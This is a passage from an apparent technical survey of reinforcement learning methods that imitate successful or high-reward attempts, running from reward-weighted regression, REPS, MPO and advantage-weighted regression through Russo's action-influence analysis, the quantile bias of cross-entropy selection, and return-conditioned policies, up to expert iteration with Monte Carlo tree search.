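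The robot made its first catch after 42 to 45 attempts, caught the ball regularly after about 75, and succeeded every time after 100. Kober and Peters estimate that nine-year-olds need about 35 attempts for a first catch, though the children don't become as reliable as the robot afterward.

The cross-entropy method is estimated to need 3.2 samples per parameter, or about 700 attempts in every round for 217 parameters. The robot needed far fewer in total, probably because it had little left to correct. The reward depends only on where the ball comes down, and many combinations of the 217 weights would move the landing point a few centimeters in the right direction. Random changes in the other combinations do little harm. Learning took about as long with three times as many weights, which is consistent with this explanation.

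Kober and Peters ran only PoWER on this game. They compared it with other methods on simpler tasks. On two simulated reaching movements with ten parameters, they compared it with three gradient methods and an extension of reward-weighted regression to whole movements. PoWER learned fastest and found slightly better solutions than the rest, while reward-weighted regression came last. Both methods use the same lower bound, so the large gap between them suggests that how a robot explores matters more than the weighting. PoWER also did best when a real robot arm had to swing up a heavy pendulum, in three runs per method.

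All these methods search near their starting point, so their results depended heavily on the demonstration. In a simulated task of swinging a ball into a cup in front of the robot, PoWER needed about 300 attempts if the initial movement hit the cup below the middle, and the best gradient method became unreliable. None of the policies learned in simulation worked on the real robot without changes.

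### Adding 100 to every reward

Weights proportional to reward depend on where zero is on the reward scale. If two equally likely actions earn 1 and 3, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Adding 100 to both rewards does not change the task, but the weights become 0.495 and 0.505. The better action then takes about 112 rounds to reach a probability of 0.9, instead of two. One of Brun and Sun's bounds on the number of rounds shows the same effect, because it is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the best and second-best rewards. Adding 100 shrinks that logarithm by a factor of 56.

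Subtracting the lowest return from every return isn't a good remedy, because one very low return can make the differences among the others negligible. If the returns are 1, 3 and −1,000, the shifted returns are 1,001, 1,003 and 0, and the first two attempts again count almost equally.

Exponential weights avoid the problem. Each attempt gets a weight proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, and adding a constant to every return multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels. But the weights now depend on the units of the reward, and someone has to choose the *temperature* $\beta$:

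| Rewards | Proportional weights | Exponential, temperature 1 | Exponential, temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 101 and 103 | 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| 10 and 30 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.12 and 0.88 |

A very low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the best attempt, like an elite set of one, and a very high temperature weights all attempts almost equally. The ball-in-a-cup reward was already an exponential weight on the squared distance, with a fixed temperature of 0.01.

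The exponential can also change which policy is best. The lower bound still holds, but it now guarantees a rise in the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ instead of the average return. Suppose one action always earns 2, while another earns 0 or 3 with equal chances. The safe action has the higher average return, 2 against 1.5. With a temperature of 1, however, its average weight is 7.4 and the gamble's is 10.5, so the fit shifts toward the gamble. With a temperature of 10, the average weights are 1.22 and 1.17, so the fit shifts toward the safe action.

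*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) showed that transforming the rewards can change which policy is best, even if the transformation keeps their order and satisfies a few technical conditions. Peters and Schaal had assumed that it could not. The paper's convergence proof, which is for policies without a neural network or other approximation, therefore allows only linear transformations.

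### A temperature from a KL limit

It is hard to know in advance whether a temperature of 1 or 10 suits a new task. A limit on how far the policy may move in one round is easier to choose, because it doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) started from such a limit in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. They were concerned that a policy that jumps to the best action seen so far will stop exploring and settle on a mediocre solution.

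For a single decision, let $q(a)$ be the old probabilities and $p(a)$ the new ones. The problem is to maximize the expected reward within a fixed KL divergence $\epsilon$ of the old policy:

$$\max_p \sum_a p(a) R(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p \,\|\, q) \le \epsilon$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price $\eta$ for each unit of divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(a)$ to zero then gives

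$$p(a) = \frac{q(a)\, e^{R(a)/\eta}}{\sum_b q(b)\, e^{R(b)/\eta}}$$

So exponential weights are the exact answer to this problem, and the temperature is the price of moving away from the old policy. To find the right price, one minimizes a function of $\eta$ alone, the *dual function*:

$$g(\eta) = \eta\,\epsilon + \eta \ln \sum_a q(a)\, e^{R(a)/\eta}$$

Its slope at any $\eta$ is $\epsilon$ minus the divergence that temperature would produce. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the divergence equals $\epsilon$, the largest policy change allowed.

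For the rewards 1 and 3, a limit of 0.1 gives a temperature of about 2.1 and raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.72. If the rewards are 10 and 30, the temperature becomes 21 and the probability is still 0.72. Adding 100 to both rewards changes neither the temperature nor the probability. A limit of 0.5 would raise the probability to 0.95. Someone still has to choose the limit, and Peters and colleagues note that a very large one can destroy the policy.

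In tasks with many steps, an action also affects which states come next. The full method therefore limits the change in the joint distribution of states and actions, and requires the new state distribution to be one the new policy would produce. The Lagrange multipliers on this second requirement act as a value function. The exponent then contains the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, and a single minimization yields both the values and the temperature.

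Peters and colleagues averaged 150 runs on three small test problems, and their method learned faster than two policy-gradient methods whose settings they had tuned for best performance. In a table tennis simulation, where the program had to choose a suitable stroke for each ball, the result depended on the starting policy. Learning could stall at a success rate of about 39 percent when it started from about 24 percent, but reached up to 59 percent with a better starting policy. The KL limit slows premature convergence but doesn't always prevent it.

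### Neural networks and learned values

The later versions replaced hand-designed policies with neural networks. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, kept the exponential weights and the dual function but applied them to the output of a critic. Their algorithm, MPO, repeats these steps:

1. Train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ from stored experience, including experience from older policies.
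2. For each of many stored states, draw several actions from the current policy and weight each by $e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$, with $\eta$ from a KL limit.
3. Fit the policy network to the weighted actions, with a second KL limit on how far it may move.

The critic makes it possible to compare several actions in the same state without trying any of them. It also removes much of the bias toward gambles, because the exponential now applies to an estimated average. In the example above, the gamble has an estimated value of 1.5, so the safe action gets the larger weight.

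The second limit guards against a large network overfitting the weights, which come from a handful of sampled actions and an imperfect critic. The algorithm gets its name from this step. "Maximum a posteriori" estimation is a maximum-likelihood fit with a preference for certain parameters, here those near the current policy.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on simulated control tasks, including one with a humanoid body that had 56 degrees of freedom. MPO often solved the tasks about ten times faster than the best earlier methods, with the same settings for every task except the number of samples collected between updates. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) still used MPO to train agents that learn from the behavior of others.

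MPO has several parts that need to work together. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, looked for something simpler and reduced each round to two supervised fits. The first trains a network to predict the return from each state, $V(s)$. The second fits the policy to the recorded actions with weights of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a} - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R_{s,a}$ is the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The difference in the numerator is an estimate of the advantage.

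Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't change the relative exponential weights of actions within a state, but it matters when a neural network has to fit all states at once. Suppose the returns are 10 and 12 in one state and 0 and 2 in another. With a temperature of 1 and no subtraction, the first state's actions weigh about 22,000 times as much as the second's, and the network learns almost nothing about the second state. After subtracting the average return in each state, both have advantages of −1 and 1 and count equally. A policy stored as a table doesn't have this problem because it fits each state separately. Weights proportional to return cause a milder version of the problem. As Štrupl and colleagues point out, a network trained with them is penalized more for errors in states with high values.

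Peng and colleagues also used a constant temperature instead of searching for one, which worked about as well for them. But an attempt with an advantage of 10 would again get a weight of about 22,000, so they capped the weights to keep such attempts from destabilizing training. They fit the policy to a store of recent attempts from several earlier policies instead of discarding the data after each round. The baseline is then the average value across those policies, which one network can learn directly.

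Advantage-weighted regression was competitive with established algorithms on a standard set of simulated control tasks from OpenAI, and it did far better than plain reward-weighted regression. Peng and colleagues also used it to teach a simulated humanoid a spinning kick and a simulated dog to canter. Because the method learns from recorded actions, it can train on a fixed dataset.

The simplification causes a problem when states are continuous, because the same state almost never occurs twice and the data usually contain only one action for each. Every weight is positive, so training still moves the policy toward an action with an advantage of −1, with a weight of 0.37. If the data contain no other action for that state, a sufficiently flexible network fits them best by copying the recorded action, whether it was good or bad. The weights then matter only to the extent that the network treats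 similar states alike. MPO avoids this by comparing several actions in each state, but it depends on the accuracy of its critic for actions that nobody has tried there. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) similarly extended advantage-weighted regression with learned $Q$ values, for tasks where data are scarce.

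## What imitating successes optimizes, and how chance misleads it

The lower bound behind reward-weighted regression guarantees that a round of imitation won't lower the average return, but it doesn't give the size of the gain. Štrupl and colleagues proved that, for policies stored as tables, reward-weighted regression multiplies the probability of each action by exactly $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. Success conditioning makes the same update, and Russo worked out what this update optimizes.

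### The gain from one round

Take a single decision in which the policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the action succeeds with probability $Q(a)$, and the average success rate is $V$. The new policy chooses $a$ with probability $\pi(a)Q(a)/V$. Its success rate is the sum of $\pi(a)Q(a)^2/V$ over all actions, so the relative gain is

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)^2}{V^2} - 1 = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\,(Q(a)-V)^2}{V^2}$$

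The right-hand side is the variance of the success rates across actions, divided by the square of their average. Russo calls this quantity *action-influence*. It is large when the outcome depends heavily on which action the policy picks, and zero when all the actions it uses work equally well.

In the earlier task with success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.06 and the average is 0.5, so the action-influence is 0.06/0.25 = 0.24. This matches the first round's 24 percent increase in the success rate, from 0.5 to 0.62.

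Action-influence also measures how far the policy moves. The *chi-squared distance* between a new distribution $p$ and an old one $q$ is

$$\chi^2(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - 1\right)^2$$

Here the ratio of new to old probability is $Q(a)/V$, and substituting it gives the action-influence again. The relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the spread of the success rates are therefore equal. Russo proves that this also holds in every state of tasks with many steps, if "improvement" means the gain from choosing one action with the new policy and all later ones with the old policy.

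The equality explains why success conditioning can be slow. In Russo's example, one action succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the policy starts by choosing them equally often. After one round of success conditioning, it chooses them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, while always choosing the better action would give 0.505. One round therefore closes 1 percent of the gap, and the better action needs 110 rounds to reach a probability of 0.9. Progress is slow because both actions succeed about equally often, so the successes contain them in nearly equal shares. More data wouldn't help, because the example already assumes an unlimited number of attempts.

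### A trust region with an automatic radius

Many policy-gradient methods limit how far the policy may move in one update, because their estimate of the gain is only accurate near the old policy. The permitted area is a *trust region*. Success conditioning has no explicit limit, but Russo proves that it solves a problem of this kind exactly:

$$\max_{\pi'} \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+(s)\, \chi^2(s) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\, I(s)$$

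The objective is the first-order gain, which is the sum of the advantages $A(s,a)$ of the new policy's actions, weighted by $d(s)$, the average number of times the old policy visits each state. In the constraint, $\chi^2(s)$ is the distance between the two policies in state $s$, $I(s)$ is the action-influence in that state, and $d^+(s)$ counts visits on successful trajectories only. The old policy and the task therefore determine the radius of the trust region, so nobody has to choose it.

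The proof is short for a single decision. The relative gain is a weighted dot product of two vectors: the relative change in each action's probability, and each action's advantage divided by $V$. If the first vector can't be longer than the second, the dot product is largest when the two are equal. Success conditioning makes them equal because it changes each action's probability by a fraction equal to the action's advantage divided by $V$.

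With several steps, the first-order gain is an estimate, because it assumes that the new policy visits each state as often as the old one did. Suppose an attempt must pass two stages, each offering a choice between an action that works with probability 0.8 and one that works with probability 0.4. An agent that chooses each action half the time passes each stage 60 percent of the time and both stages 36 percent of the time. The action-influence is 0.11 at each stage, so the first-order gain is 22 percent. The true gain is 23.5 percent, because better choices at the first stage let the agent reach the second stage more often, where its choices have also improved. The estimate can also be too high, if the states where the policy's choices improved most are ones it now visits less often.

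The chi-squared distance is very sensitive to increases in the probability of rare actions. With a KL limit of 1, in the direction that relative entropy policy search uses, an action with a probability of one in a million can rise to almost 10 percent, but with a chi-squared limit of 1 it can rise to only 0.1 percent. Success conditioning itself can multiply a probability by at most one over the success rate, so if the policy already succeeds half the time, even the probability of an action that never fails can only double. The chi-squared distance is much less sensitive to dropping actions, and dropping one of two equally likely actions gives a distance of just 1. Trust Region Policy Optimization, an influential policy-gradient method, uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from relative entropy policy search, and that divergence becomes infinite if the new policy drops an action.

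Russo suggests using the size of the policy change as an easy forecast of the improvement. Measuring a new policy's success rate requires making and scoring new attempts, while measuring its distance from the old policy requires only the two policies' action probabilities in states already recorded. The forecast is reliable only if the new policy matches the ideal one. Suppose two actions work equally well, but seven of ten recorded successes happen to come from the first. A policy that imitates these ten changes by 0.16, but its success rate does not improve. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

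### Why only the first gradient step is REINFORCE

To see why the first gradient step on fresh successes points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step, write the success rate as the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over trajectories, where $R$ is 0 or 1. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln p_\theta(\tau) = J(\theta) \cdot \text{average of } \nabla \ln p_\theta(\tau) \text{ over successes}$$

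Imitation follows the average on the right, and REINFORCE multiplies that average by the success rate $J(\theta)$, so the two steps differ only in length.

However, the equation requires successes sampled from the current policy, and after the first step the recorded successes come from an older one. In the three-action task, further steps on the first batch move the action probabilities to 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which are the three actions' shares of the recorded successes. There the imitation gradient is zero and training stops. The policy gradient isn't zero, because moving more probability to the best action would still raise the success rate from 0.62 toward 0.8.

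Russo describes REINFORCE as success conditioning that collects new data after every step. In success conditioning, the target of imitation stays fixed between batches, so the policy that collects the data can differ from the one being trained. Russo considers it promising to add exploration to the data collection deliberately.

### Convergence over many rounds

An update that always improves a policy could still stop improving it before it reaches the optimum. Štrupl and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen with reward-weighted regression, provided that all rewards are positive, the first policy gives every action some probability and no neural network approximates the policy or the values. A state's value rises whenever the actions the policy uses there differ in value, so the policy can't settle on a mixture of good and bad actions. The proof also covers continuous states and actions,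 as in robotics. To illustrate the result, they ran the exact update on a grid of four connected rooms with a goal in one corner. Average performance over 100 random starting policies converged smoothly to the optimum.

With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The factor depends on the ratio of the second-best action's value to the best action's value. If the ratio is 0.5/0.8, as in the three-action task, the factor is at most 0.79. Convergence can be slower with continuous actions, probably because some actions are almost exactly as good as the best one.

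"Eventually" could mean after very many rounds, and the result gives no limit. Brun and Sun count from the first round instead. They also let the first policy leave out some actions, so they prove convergence only within its support. The guarantee doesn't cover states from which the first policy never succeeds.

For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, Brun and Sun prove two bounds on the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best supported reward. The first grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, but becomes useless when the two best actions are nearly equal. The second is

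$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1/D)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $D$ is the starting probability of the best action. It doesn't depend on the gap between the actions. Suppose the success rates are 0.2, 0.79 and 0.8 and the policy starts with equal probabilities. To guarantee an error below 0.005, the first bound requires 477 rounds and the second 220. Six rounds are actually enough, although the odds between the two good actions take about 55 rounds to double. Choosing the slightly worse action half the time costs very little.

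In tasks with many steps, an action's value depends on how well the agent acts afterward, so a good first move can look bad until the policy has learned the follow-up. Suppose moving left succeeds with probability 0.5, while moving right leads to a second choice between a good action that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a bad one that succeeds with probability 0.2. The policy starts with a 0.5 probability of going right, but then picks the good action with probability 0.1. Going right therefore succeeds with probability 0.27 at first, and the probability of going right falls to 0.35 after one round and 0.32 after two. Meanwhile the second choice improves, and after four rounds the probability of going right is back above 0.5. If the probability of picking the good action starts at 0.001 instead, the probability of going right falls to 0.03 and takes twelve rounds to recover. With small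 batches, the agent might have stopped going right by then.

Brun and Sun's bound for discounted tasks with many steps allows for such detours. It grows like $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $p$ depends on the task. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the best possible values are at most 1, and in every state the starting policy has an action worth at least 0.5, with exactly 0.5 in the worst state. Their formula gives an exponent of about 98, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by $2^{98}$. The bound proves convergence but is far too loose to help anyone plan a training run. Brun and Sun note that typical cases may converge much faster and that a better proof may lower the bound.

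### A cutoff that prefers the gamble

All these guarantees allow for random outcomes, but they require each attempt to count in proportion to its reward. The cross-entropy method instead keeps only the top-scoring fraction of attempts. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, showed that when scores are noisy, this optimizes a quantile of the score instead of its average. The 2006 paper *Cross-Entropy method* had already warned that selecting by quantile may fail on problems with random outcomes without a good estimate of the average score.

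Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The safe action's average reward is twice as high. If the agent tries each action 50 times, it gets 50 rewards of 0.6, about 15 rewards of 1 and about 35 zeros, for an average of 0.45. The top 10 percent consists of ten risky attempts that earned 1. Imitating these makes the policy choose the risky action every time, and the average reward falls to 0.30. The safe action now has zero probability, so it is never sampled in later rounds and imitation can't restore it.

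Weighting by reward gives the safe attempts a total weight of 50 × 0.6 = 30 and the risky ones a total of 15. The safe action's probability rises to two thirds, and the average reward rises to 0.50.

The result of a cutoff depends on how strict it is:

| Selection rule | Probability of the risky action after one round | Average reward | Action that wins in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 1.00 | 0.30 | risky |
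| Top 20 percent | 0.75 | 0.375 | risky |
| Top 30 percent | 0.50 | 0.45 | neither |
| Top 50 percent | 0.30 | 0.51 | safe |
| Weights proportional to reward | 0.33 | 0.50 | safe |

The long-run winner changes at 30 percent because the risky action pays off 30 percent of the time. A cutoff that keeps the top tenth favors the action with the higher 90th percentile, which is 1 for the risky action and 0.6 for the safe one. A cutoff that keeps the top half favors the safe action, because the risky action's median is 0. Keeping the top half does slightly better in the first round than weighting by reward, but whether a cutoff helps depends on the shape of the reward distributions, which the agent usually doesn't know in advance.

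Goschin and colleagues proposed a variant, *Proportional CE*, that optimizes the average score. It replaces the equal weights of the elite set with weights proportional to the score. A common implementation rescales the scores in each batch so that the worst gets a weight of 0 and the best a weight of 1. On noisy versions of established test problems, they found that the variant could replace the standard method and improve the solutions.

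Another remedy is to score each candidate by its average over several attempts. Over ten attempts, the risky action averages more than 0.6 only about 1% of the time, so it seldom beats the safe one. This requires ten times as many attempts. Averaging is easier for parameter vectors, which an agent can run repeatedly, than for single actions in states that may never recur.

Noise doesn't always change the ranking. In Tetris, the standard deviation of a controller's scores is about as large as their average. If the score distribution also has roughly the same shape for every controller, the controller with the best average also has the best 90th percentile. This may be one reason why Thiery and Scherrer didn't find better controllers by playing more games with each.

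*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) adapts the cross-entropy method to language-model agents, whose attempts can be long, noisy and hard to repeat under the same conditions. Its algorithm softens the cutoff by storing past attempts, drawing small random groups of them and keeping the best few in each group. A mediocre attempt can therefore be kept if the rest of its group is weak. If the agent in the example keeps the best of every ten random attempts, the safe action has a probability of about 0.20 after the first round instead of zero. The risky action still becomes more likely, and would still dominate in the long run.

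de Vries and colleagues show that the preference for risk in their method is bounded and depends on the share of each group it keeps. They attribute it to ranking itself, which reduces the influence of extreme scores but discards information about averages. By their analysis, GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same prompt, is neutral toward risk.

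### When a higher threshold helps

Selecting attempts by threshold is common even where rewards are graded, and Russo's theory explains both its appeal and its danger. The theory starts by turning graded returns into successes and failures without changing the objective. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an attempt with a return of 0.6 is labeled a success with probability 0.6. The success rate then equals the average return, so imitating the labeled successes improves the average return.

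A threshold replaces these labels with a different definition of success. Russo compares the first-order gains of the two definitions in any state:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the threshold}}{\text{gain with faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \text{correlation}$$

Here $\tilde I(s)$ is the action-influence under the threshold. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions. A threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them in roughly the right order.

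The safe and risky actions illustrate both cases. With faithful labels, they succeed at rates of 0.6 and 0.3. The action-influence is 0.11, and the average reward rises by 0.05. If success means a reward of at least 0.5, the rates are 1 and 0.3. The action-influence rises to 0.29, the correlation is 1, and the gain is 1.6 times as large. If success means a reward of 1, the rates are 0 and 0.3. The action-influence is 1, but the correlation is −1 because the success rates rank the actions in reverse order of average reward. The formula then gives −3 times the faithful gain, a loss of 0.15, which is the fall from 0.45 to 0.30 in the table.

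Russo also simulated a choice among 100 actions. One is reliable, with rewards usually close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 are erratic, averaging 0.5 with most rewards near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds improve the policy much more than faithful labels do. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action passes 92 percent of the time and a typical erratic one about 30 percent. But at 0.99, the reliable action passes only 1.5 percent of the time and a typical erratic one 6 percent, so imitating the actions that pass makes the policy worse.

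The best threshold is therefore below the highest observed returns. Finding it requires knowing how reliable each action is, which a plain threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. In practice, one can check whether a new policy's average return has risen and lower the threshold if it hasn't.

### Asking for a high return

Some methods skip explicit selection. A *return-conditioned* policy, such as the Decision Transformer, learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the policy outputs the actions that preceded such returns in the data. Specifying a return that only lucky attempts achieved is as risky as setting the threshold too high.

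*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a dataset that contains three actions equally often. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is also random, with a negative average, and never returns exactly 1. Among the attempts that returned 1, two thirds used the first action and one third the second. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 will choose actions in the same proportions and average −0.17, even though the first action guarantees 1. More data won't help, because the proportions stay the same.

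The safe action returns 1 twice as often as the gamble, so further rounds of fresh attempts with the same target would converge on the safe action. A policy that learns once from a fixed dataset doesn't get those rounds. If the target were higher than anything the safe action can return, extra rounds would only strengthen the preference for gambling.

Paster and colleagues also prove that the targets such a policy can reliably reach are those for which selecting trajectories by the target leaves the odds of the environment's random outcomes unchanged. Selecting for a return of 1 changes those odds, because the gamble always wins in the selected trajectories but wins half the time in reality. Selecting the trajectories that used the safe action leaves the odds as they were.

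ESPER tries to group trajectories independently of chance events. One network assigns trajectories to clusters, and a second predicts the next state using the cluster label. Training penalizes the first network if its labels improve these predictions, since such labels must contain information about chance events. ESPER then assigns each trajectory the average return of its cluster, and the policy learns to choose actions given that average instead of the return of one lucky or unlucky attempt.

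Paster and colleagues compared it with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a value-based method for fixed datasets, on three tasks with random outcomes. The best possible average score is 1 in each:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

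These results are averages over three training runs. CQL solved the gambling task because it estimates average values, but it did worse than the Decision Transformer in Connect Four. So avoiding the bias from luck isn't enough if the value estimates are poor.

Earlier tests had hidden the problem because most used simulated walking robots and Atari games. In these settings, the same actions lead to nearly the same result each time, so an agent can do well by repeating a sequence that worked once. Russo cites a second analysis from the same year, by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, as finding that return-conditioned policies recover the best policy only under strong assumptions.

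Imitation can also go wrong when an agent has several goals. Russo credits Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, in *Imitating past successes can be very suboptimal* (2022), with noting that the success-conditioned policy improves when there is a single goal. Relabeling failed attempts with the goal they reached can break this guarantee. Suppose one action reaches goal Y 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails. A second action reaches X or Y with equal chances. The agent always uses the first action when told to reach Y and the second when told to reach X. After 100 attempts at each goal, 90 attempts with the first action and 50 with the second have ended at Y. If the agent imitates all 140 as examples of reaching Y, it uses the second action 36 percent of the time, and its success rate at Y falls from 90 to 76 percent. The new policy improves only on the mixture of policies that produced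 the data, which reaches Y 70 percent of the time.

### When the actions determine the outcome

A trajectory may succeed partly because the agent happened to pick good actions, because the environment happened to respond well, or both. Imitation can reproduce the actions but not the environment's responses. If the same actions always lead to the same outcome, the only luck is in which actions the agent picked.

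Suppose the task is to enter a two-digit code, and the policy guesses both digits at random. It succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but every success contains the same two digits, so a policy that imitates the successes succeeds every time. Russo points out that with deterministic transitions, the success-conditioned policy visits each state as often as the successful trajectories did. Those trajectories all succeeded, so one exact round of imitation would raise the success rate to 1 wherever the old policy ever succeeded. Progress was slow in the three-action task because of chance in the environment, which sometimes made the best action fail and the worst one work.

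Deterministic transitions also limit the damage from imperfect imitation. Russo bounds the difference between the success rates of the learned policy and the ideal one by

$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the excess imitation loss per trajectory. $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often successful trajectories visited the state and how often the ideal policy will visit it. With deterministic transitions, $M$ is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 0.10.

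Chance makes $M$ larger. Suppose a shortcut opens in 10 percent of attempts, whatever the agent does. Attempts with the shortcut always succeed, and the rest succeed 10 percent of the time. The shortcut then appears in 53 percent of the successes used for training but will appear in only 10 percent of future attempts, so an error made without the shortcut counts for less during training than it will in use. $M$ is 5.3 and the bound rises to 0.23.

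Writing text is deterministic in this sense, because choosing a token appends it. Outcomes can again depend on luck if the text operates a live system, such as a website that responds differently each time. Information hidden from the agent has the same effect. For example, a shuffled deck has a fixed order, but the next card is random to a player who can't see it.

Luck still has some effect when the policy is a neural network, even if transitions are deterministic, because the network has to apply what it learned to new problems. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets about a quarter of the answers right, and a filter for correct answers keeps those guesses. A policy that memorized them would answer the same questions perfectly, but guessing on new questions would still be right only about a quarter of the time.

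## Expert iteration: let tree search supply the better moves

In the methods so far, the policy can imitate a better action only after trying it by chance, and even then the action becomes more likely only slowly. Suppose a policy has two moves in a board position. It plays A 99 percent of the time and wins 40 percent of those games, and it plays B 1 percent of the time and wins 80 percent. One round of success conditioning raises B's probability from 1 percent to 2. A player who tested both moves before choosing would switch to B at once.

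Expert iteration trains a policy on moves found by search. A slow procedure, the *expert*, uses the current policy to look ahead from a position and find better moves. The policy, or *apprentice*, then learns to make those moves without looking ahead. A better apprentice makes the next search more accurate, and the cycle repeats. A move that the policy almost never plays can become the training target once the search has tried it enough to estimate its value. The search also evaluates each position separately, so the apprentice no longer copies every bad move from a won game.

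### Rollouts in backgammon, classifiers on a bicycle

The simplest way to look ahead is a *rollout*, in which the program makes a move, has the existing policy finish the game for both sides many times, and averages the results. *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994) describes using rollouts on parallel supercomputers to improve a program's play. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) reports how much rollouts help policies of very different strengths.

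A backgammon position offers about 20 legal moves, and the good ones often differ in value by only 0.01 points. A single decision therefore took tens of thousands of rollouts, or about a million decisions by the underlying policy, even though the program dropped clearly bad moves early. On 800 test positions, a simple network's moves were on average 0.040 points worse than the best ones. Rollouts with the same network reduced that loss to 0.0124. Rollouts tended to help stronger policies more, cutting the loss by a factor of 2.5 for random play and up to 6.6 for TD-Gammon, a very strong program. Tesauro and Galperin distrusted the 6.6 figure because the test positions were graded using TD-Gammon's own rollouts.

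They only proposed training a policy on the results. Lagoudakis and Parr did it in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification* (2003) and a companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*. They sampled states, estimated the value of every action in each state by rollouts, and labeled the state with the best action. A classifier trained to predict these labels became the policy for the next round of rollouts. Where a statistical test found no clearly best action, they marked only the clearly bad actions as wrong, so the classifier could pick any of the others.

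Starting from random actions, the method learned to balance a simulated pendulum in one or two rounds with about 200 states. Learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target a kilometer away took about 5,000 states when they were spread evenly over the possible states, but only 1,000 when they were drawn from those the improved policy would visit. CBMPI, which later rivaled the cross-entropy method in Tetris, belongs to the same family of methods.

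### Searching a tree

Rollouts evaluate a move as if both players will keep using the current policy. A move might win against nine of the opponent's ten replies and lose to the tenth. If the policy picks replies at random, rollouts give the move a value of 0.9 no matter how many the program runs, even though a competent opponent would always play the tenth reply and win.

*Monte Carlo tree search* avoids this mistake by using the results of earlier simulations to choose the moves in later ones. It stores a tree of positions. For each move $a$ in a position $s$, it records the number of simulations that have used the move, $n(s,a)$, and their average result, $Q(s,a)$. One simulation has four steps:

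1. From the current position, repeatedly choose the move with the highest score, until the simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Add that position to the tree.
3. Estimate its value, either by finishing the game with random moves or with a value network.
4. Update the count and the average of every move along the path, each from the point of view of the player who made it.

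In the best-known version, UCT, the score in step 1 is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position and $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks when the search tries a move and grows slowly while the search neglects it, so weak moves get an occasional second look and promising ones get most of the simulations. In the example, the tenth reply soon has the best record for the opponent, the simulations concentrate on it, and the average for the original move falls from 0.9 toward 0. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

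Plain UCT has no idea where to start, so it spends many simulations on moves that any experienced player would ignore. A policy network can point it in the right direction through a further bonus:

$$w\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{n(s,a) + 1}$$

With a weight $w$ of 100, a move that the network gives a probability of 0.2 starts with a bonus of 20, far above any possible average result. After 99 visits, the bonus has fallen to 0.2. The search thus chooses which moves to try first mostly by the network's probabilities, then keeps trying the ones with good results.

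The network is then trained to predict each move's share of the visits. If 10,000 simulations split into 6,000, 3,500 and 500 among three moves, the training targets are probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. This is the same weighted maximum-likelihood fit as in reward-weighted regression, with shares of visits in place of shares of reward.

### Hex on a 9 by 9 board

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration under that name and tested it on Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Only one player can succeed, and the game cannot end in a draw.

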